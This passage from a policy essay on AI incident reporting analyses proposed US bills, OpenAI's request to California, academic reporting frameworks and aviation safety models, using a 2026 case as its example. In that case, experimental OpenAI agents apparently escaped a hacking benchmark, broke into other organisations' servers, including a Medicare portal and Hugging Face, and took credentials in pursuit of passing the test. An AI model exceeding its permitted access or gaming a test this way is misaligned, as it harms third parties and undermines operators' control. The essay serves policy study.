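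Criminal law adds to the worry. Computer-crime statutes in the US and Australia generally require the accused to have intended, or at least known about, the unauthorised access, so an operator whose agent strayed from a research task has a good defence. But a frank notice gives the police everything else: the date, the method, and the identity of whoever ran the agent. Two weeks after OpenAI's email, a prime minister asked in public about a police referral. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) relays a Guardian report that the company will face no criminal penalty, but OpenAI couldn't have been sure of that in August.

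A civil claim is more likely. The main US computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also lets victims sue, generally if they have lost at least $5,000 in a year. The cost of investigating a break-in counts toward that amount, and almost any company that hired forensic specialists would spend at least that much. The victim must still prove intent under the Act, but it can also plead negligence and use the operator's own notice as evidence. In its November lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, California relies on the company's own admissions about losing control of its agents.

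None of this proves that fear of liability delayed the Medicare notice. Kwon gave a different reason, and no published document contradicts him. But a company's lawyers will usually want to read such a notice before it goes out, and they will have these risks in mind.

The Australian review recognised the problem and recommended exploring protections for AI developers that disclose incidents or near misses, "analogous to existing Limited Use protections". Those protections restrict how government agencies may use information that a company volunteers about a cyber attack on its own systems, so that asking for help doesn't easily lead to an enforcement case. The model suits reports to an authority, but it doesn't limit a private victim's right to sue. It probably shouldn't, because the victim has done nothing wrong and has bills to pay. A narrower rule that stopped courts from treating a warning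 as an admission of fault would remove most of the fear. The victim could still prove the facts in the ordinary way.

The review's other main idea was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company hasn't taken reasonable steps to stop the harm. That would remove the defence that nobody intended the break-in. If Australia adopts the offence, parliament should specify that a prompt warning is one of the reasonable steps. Otherwise, a company that finds an old break-in in its logs would have one more reason not to disclose it.

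### Waiting for a complete account

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected. He said the company had since learned that it is better to tell them early, even with partial information.

OpenAI had a case for doing some checking before it notified anyone. It has now told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, and the review behind those notices covers about 50 petabytes of data. An agent doing research visits many websites, and most visits are innocent. If OpenAI had written to every organisation at the first odd-looking log entry, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare might have received an alarming message about an agent that had downloaded public tables. A vague warning can also lead a security team to search the wrong systems.

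That supports a few days of checking, but only where it is unclear whether the agent did anything wrong. The Medicare case was clear, because the log would have shown commands running on a government server. To act, Services Australia needed to know which service was affected, roughly when, how the agent got in, and whom to call. OpenAI presumably had the first three by 12 August, when its security team had documented the incident. The flaw stayed open for the next 29 days, and anyone else could have found it the way the agent did.

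Waiting did not produce a reliable account. After four weeks OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but less than three weeks later it listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. A short notice in mid-August, stating that OpenAI did not yet know whether the model had accessed credentials, would have been more accurate than the email it eventually sent and would have prompted the agency to change its passwords a month sooner. The GDPR allows reports in phases for this reason, and OpenAI's first message to Hugging Face about stolen credentials, in July, was a partial notice of this kind.

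## Bills and proposals for AI incident reporting

When OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare break-in on 12 August, no law clearly set a deadline for the company to report it. Several bills in the US Congress would set such deadlines, and researchers have proposed better ways to record incidents and pass on warnings. Under most of these proposals, a government would learn about an escaped agent much sooner than under existing law, but the proposals would do less for the organisation that the agent entered.

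### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists four cosponsors and shows that the bill went to two House committees. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November and promised to release the full text later. The July text details the duty to report incidents, though the revision may have changed parts of it.

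As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer by the same computing threshold as California's law. The developer must report a "critical safety incident", a term California's law also uses, if any of four triggers is met.

| Trigger | Must harm have occurred? | Did the July 2026 intrusion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out | No | There is no sign of it |
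| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Yes | No, the damage was far too small |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | No | Very probably |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | No, but it must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably |

The bill's wording follows California's SB 53 closely, but its triggers for stolen weights and loss of control do not require death or injury. That change alone would probably have made the July intrusion reportable. The bill grew out of a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws. The draft had already dropped the need for actual harm, but it had no deception trigger and allowed 15 days for a report. The July bill added a deception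 trigger and cut the deadline to 72 hours.

The bill doesn't define "loss of control". The term could cover any case where an agent leaves the environment meant to contain it, or only cases where the developer can no longer stop the agent. OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the test on 27 June and decided not to, so under the narrower reading a lawyer could argue that the company still had control that day. The broader reading is more useful, because an operator that doesn't know where its agents are can't decide whether to stop them. Congress should define the term itself, because the bill's rulemaking powers don't clearly extend to defining it.

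As in New York, the 72 hours start once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A similar 24-hour rule covers imminent danger to life. The required contents of the report are much the same as California's, although Commerce Department officials could require more by regulation.

A company that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day of delay counts as a separate violation. If the Medicare break-in had counted as a loss of control under the bill, OpenAI's report would have been due by 15 August, because its record is dated 12 August. If OpenAI had filed on 10 September, the day it emailed Services Australia, the report would have been 26 days late and the company could have owed $26 million. California's maximum for the same failure is $1 million. The bill's reporting section doesn't require notice to the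 affected organisation, so OpenAI could also have filed on 15 August, owed nothing, and left Services Australia uninformed until September.

#### Who would read the reports

Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of the July text, points out that the June draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and special pay for technical experts. The July bill creates the post in a definition and provides neither the funding nor the special pay. This is a serious defect in a bill with a 72-hour reporting deadline, because a short deadline achieves little if nobody reads the reports promptly.

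The Under Secretary would have to limit access to each report to staff with a specific need to know. State attorneys general could opt in to receive copies and could sue over violations. Neither provision requires anyone to contact victims, and the confidentiality rule could make cautious officials less willing to do so.

One overlooked provision of the bill would require large developers to register with the department and name three contacts, one of them responsible for answering inquiries under the Act. The government would publish the list of developers but withhold the contacts. If a company had an unidentified AI agent in its records, as Hugging Face did on 13 July, officials could use those contacts to forward the company's query to every registered developer on the same day.

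#### What changed after July

The July bill would have overridden state laws on incident reporting, including those in California, New York and Illinois. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to this and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that in August one of the cosponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, sought to add language on containing AI models because of the Hugging Face intrusion, and asked for the committee to take up the bill in September.

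The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), so a state could require developers to warn the organisations their agents had entered. The July text might have overridden such a requirement. The change may have lost the bill some Republican support, since Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

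### Three other bills in Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, before the agents had reached Hugging Face. The bill would let the Commerce Department decide which models to cover, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from his office, describes a duty to report dangerous capabilities as well as security breaches and safety incidents. A developer might therefore have to report that its agents could take over a package server even if they had never left the test environment. This would give the government its earliest warning, but the date a dangerous capability appeared is harder to establish than the date of a break-in, so a deadline based on it would be easier to dispute.

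The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, and the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, go well beyond reporting. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compare the bills' testing and licensing rules but don't describe any deadlines for reporting incidents. Some of those rules would still affect what the government learns about incidents.

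MONITOR would require federal approval before a company released an advanced model. A regulator reviewing an application would have good reason to ask whether the model had escaped during testing, and a company seeking approval would have an incentive to answer. But OpenAI never meant to release the experimental model that broke into the Medicare portal, so a regulator reviewing release applications might never have asked about it.

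SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. These evaluators might have heard about the message board in OpenAI's package server in May, but their testing wouldn't necessarily involve reading the company's security alerts.

The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could then have sought its investigation costs without showing that OpenAI meant to break in. A developer that has to pay for the damage can save money by warning the victim early, but only if it expects the victim to find out anyway. If the victim would probably never notice, as Services Australia didn't, the developer saves more by keeping quiet. The liability rule therefore needs a separate duty to give notice, with a penalty large enough to outweigh that saving.

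Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs in the next one.

### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. According to The Next Web, OpenAI defined a potential serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

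That definition fits what happened in July much better than anything in SB 53. It requires no injuries, and the word "could" would cover a failed attempt. But an incident must meet both halves of the definition. The application the agents took over at Modal had no login, so they bypassed no security control there, and it may have held nothing confidential. An agent that hijacks a badly secured computer to attack somebody else could therefore fall outside the definition until it reaches its next target.

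OpenAI's request to California would add little on reporting. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the request as going beyond reporting to monitoring, and neither that account nor The Next Web's mentions a new deadline or a duty to warn victims. If California required the monitoring but kept its present definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect and record an intrusion like July's without having to report it. Hugging Face's chief executive had gone further on 3 August, calling for laws that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

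Critics mostly questioned OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that expensive monitoring could become a "moat" protecting large developers from smaller competitors. OpenAI had made a similar argument a year earlier, when it sought fewer state rules and warned Governor Gavin Newsom that young companies couldn't absorb the costs. Business Insider's Pranav Dixit, quoted by The Next Web, noted that OpenAI could advertise how capable its unreleased models were and take credit for restraining them.

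The argument that a monitoring rule would protect OpenAI from smaller competitors depends on which companies have to comply. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with revenues above $500 million, and a monitoring rule with the same threshold would exempt most start-ups. Kimura worries that lawmakers would later extend it. Dixit may be right about the motive, but that isn't a reason to reject the rule, and Kimura accepted that the proposal could both help OpenAI and be necessary.

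OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, and no amendment appears to have followed. On 4 September, Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies for a voluntary pact on the pace of development, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They said the pact should be independently verified and shouldn't replace government action.

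### Records, flaw reports and a common form

Faster reports help little if they omit what investigators need. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan's framework (2025) divides the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built and trained the agent, contextual factors from its surroundings, such as a malicious instruction on a web page, and cognitive factors from how it handles the task, such as misreading a request. All three were present in the July incident. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, the agents could get out through the package server, and they treated other companies' computers as a means of passing a test.

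Each group needs different evidence. Documentation and access to the system help establish what the developer built. Details of the tools show what the agent could do, and the activity logs contain its instructions, its written reasoning and its actions in order. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers and the companies deploying agents keep this material for investigators.

How long records are kept matters a great deal when nobody notices an incident at first. With a 60-day limit, OpenAI would have found its 54-day-old record of the Medicare break-in only six days before it was deleted. Anthropic would have lost the transcript of the break-in that Claude carried out in April, because the company didn't start looking until after 21 July. A year seems a sensible minimum for records of hacking tests, despite the cost of storage. The framework is less help with the victims' side of an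 incident, since Modal and Hugging Face neither developed nor deployed the agents.

Arnold and Llerena would ask for much of the same information, and would also ask how long the developer took to detect the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and how quickly it alerted the affected parties. The last question would be easy to adopt because the July FRONTIER bill lets the Under Secretary add items to the report by regulation. The department could ask which organisations an agent had reached and when the developer had told each of them. A developer that has to report that it hasn't yet told an affected organisation will usually try to do so.

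They also suggest relaxing the deadlines for full reports on events like the Hugging Face breach, with a simple notice first if reporting quickly would interfere with the response. A later deadline makes sense for a report meant to teach the government about AI but not for a warning about stolen passwords, which is a good reason to put the two in separate rules.

#### Telling every developer about a flaw

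*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) addresses flaws that outsiders discover in AI systems. It proposes a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a body that would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect. Such a body would be useful because the same flaw often appears in different AI systems. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on a competitor's model, but a researcher who reports it to one developer has no easy way to reach the rest.

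The proposal covers flaws rather than incidents like the one at Hugging Face, but the same body could have sent the intruder's technical identifiers to every large developer on 16 July.

The system could also have passed a warning from OpenAI to Anthropic. OpenAI saw its agents reach the internet without permission in late May. If it had circulated a short description of how they got out, Anthropic might have checked its own tests in June instead of late July. Companies would probably want the coordinating body to remove their names, because they would be sharing embarrassing facts with competitors.

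#### The OECD's common framework

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* in 2025. It sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, including the harm, the people affected, the AI system and its task. Governments can make some of them mandatory and adapt the rest to their own laws.

The framework builds on the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which is wider than California's. The OECD definition includes harm to property and breaches of laws protecting intellectual property, so the theft of Hugging Face's private code would have a good chance of qualifying. The OECD also defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which would cover what OpenAI saw in May.

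A shared form would help officials in Australia and California see that they were reading about the same company's agents, but it neither requires anyone to file nor sets a deadline. Its criteria also describe incidents for policymakers, who rarely need technical details such as server names. Sidhu and colleagues' 2026 work on evidence scattered across several organisations suggests adding a common incident number to each organisation's report once someone has recognised that the reports concern the same incident, so that later reports from the provider, the victim and the developer can be grouped together.

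### Aviation as a model

Advocates of AI incident reporting often point to aviation, which has separate systems for learning from mistakes and investigating accidents. The system for learning from mistakes grew out of a failure to pass on a warning. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a hill. United warned only its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the hill, killing all 92 people on board.

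Since 1976 the space agency NASA has collected confidential reports of such near misses for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. The reports go to NASA because pilots didn't trust the FAA, which could take away their licences. NASA removes the names before it shares a report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for a pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, provided there was no crime or crash.

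The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the causes of aviation accidents but does not determine liability. Airlines must notify it of an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage and flight recorders, and it can demand evidence. The law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, although victims can still use the underlying facts. The Cyber Safety Review Board was a weaker version of the NTSB for cyber incidents.

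Both systems would have addressed problems at OpenAI. An employee who disagreed with the 27 June decision to let the test continue could have described it to a neutral body by 7 July without fear of blame. An investigation board could have asked why the test continued and required OpenAI to preserve the package server before restarting its tests on 7 July.

AI incidents differ from aviation accidents in several ways that matter for reporting. An airliner crash is obvious, but Services Australia didn't know it had been hacked, so an investigator would often have to wait for those responsible to disclose a breach. NASA can keep a pilot's report anonymous because there are many thousands of pilots, whereas a report about agents escaping from a hacking benchmark could only have come from a few companies. Publishing an account of a software flaw may also help someone exploit it, while an account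 of a crash doesn't help anyone cause another. International rules give the country where an aircraft crashes the right to lead the investigation and let the countries of the airline and the manufacturer take part. No such rule settled whether Australia or the United States should investigate the Medicare break-in.

Anonymity creates a further problem for victims. Unlike a near miss in aviation, an agent's intrusion into a server leaves a victim who may need to act, for example by replacing stolen passwords. Removing the names from a report also removes the information that the victim needs. Confidential reporting therefore suits staff who see worrying behaviour inside a lab, but it shouldn't excuse a developer from warning an organisation it has already harmed.

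### July 2026 under each proposal

The table shows how each proposal would have applied to OpenAI's agents if it had been in force since the spring. It leaves out the three bills whose incident deadlines are unclear.

| Proposal | Who would have reported, and to whom | By when | Warning to Hugging Face, Modal or Modal's customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | OpenAI, to the Commerce Department | 8 July, or 29 May on a wide reading of "loss of control" | Not required |
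| OpenAI's request on SB 53 | No new report, only monitoring by OpenAI | No deadline | Not required |
| Ezell and colleagues' framework | OpenAI, to investigators who asked | After an incident report | None |
| Longpre and colleagues' coordination, extended to incidents | Hugging Face, to all large developers | As early as 16 July | Possible for Modal, if the evidence pointed to its servers |
| OECD framework | Whoever national law named | No deadline | None |
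| Confidential reports, as in aviation | OpenAI's staff, to a neutral body | 7 July | General alerts only |
| Independent investigation, as in aviation | OpenAI, to an investigation board | 5 or 6 July | Possible once the board had identified them |

The FRONTIER date is based on the assumption that the signs found on 5 July gave OpenAI a reasonable belief that it had lost control of its agents. The company opened its security incident at 19:50 UTC that day, so the report would have been due by 19:50 UTC on 8 July. By then the agents had been back on the internet for almost 20 hours. A report written on 7 July could truthfully have said the problem was fixed but been out of date by the time an official read it.

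Nobody filing a report by 8 July could have named Modal's customer, whose application the agents took over on 9 July, or predicted the theft from Hugging Face. An early filing would have helped only if it had led someone to watch the agents more closely. OpenAI's own request, which adds almost nothing on disclosure, might therefore have protected Hugging Face best. The request's definition would have covered the agents' use of stolen credentials on 9 and 10 July, and an alert from a monitor then would have given OpenAI time to stop them before they reached Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

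After 20 July, OpenAI knew whom its agents had attacked, and monitoring could no longer help the other victims. Under a rule giving operators, say, 24 hours to notify every affected organisation they could identify, Modal would have been warned by 21 July and asked to pass the warning to its customer. The FRONTIER Act could include that rule in a single paragraph.

### Objections

A wide trigger would produce many reports. Under the July FRONTIER text, each of the more than 80 losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI could require a separate federal report within 72 hours. Companies might respond with brief, defensive reports written by lawyers. Arnold and Llerena partly address this by proposing that companies be allowed to combine less serious events in periodic reports, and that officials narrow the rules as they learn which events matter. Their preferred test, whether an event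 would change what the government or public believes about the risks, is too vague for a 72-hour deadline but would work well for deciding which reports to follow up. Incidents in which an agent entered someone else's system would still need individual reports.

Reports can also leak. A file describing how agents escaped from several AI labs would be valuable to criminals and foreign governments, and the July FRONTIER bill would allow copies to go to any state attorney general who opted in. This risk is a reason to keep working exploits out of the initial report, which needs only the date, the type of incident and the organisations affected. Investigators can inspect sensitive details at the company if needed. The risk of leaks is a weaker objection to notifying victims, because each victim needs to hear only about its own systems.

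Companies also complain about overlapping rules. If the revised FRONTIER Act passed and left state laws in place, a developer that discovered a reportable incident on 20 July could have to report it to the Commerce Department and New York by 23 July, the EU's AI Office by 25 July and California by 4 August. It might also have to report to Illinois and to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Overriding state laws would remove some of these filings, but it would also prevent states from making up for a weak federal law.

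A less drastic solution is to let one report serve several governments. SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with federal rules that are at least as strict, and New York could do the same. The July bill's shorter deadline and wider triggers should make it strict enough if the final law keeps them. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with countries that have signed suitable agreements. The company would still have to contact the victims itself, but it could give them the same facts on the same day.
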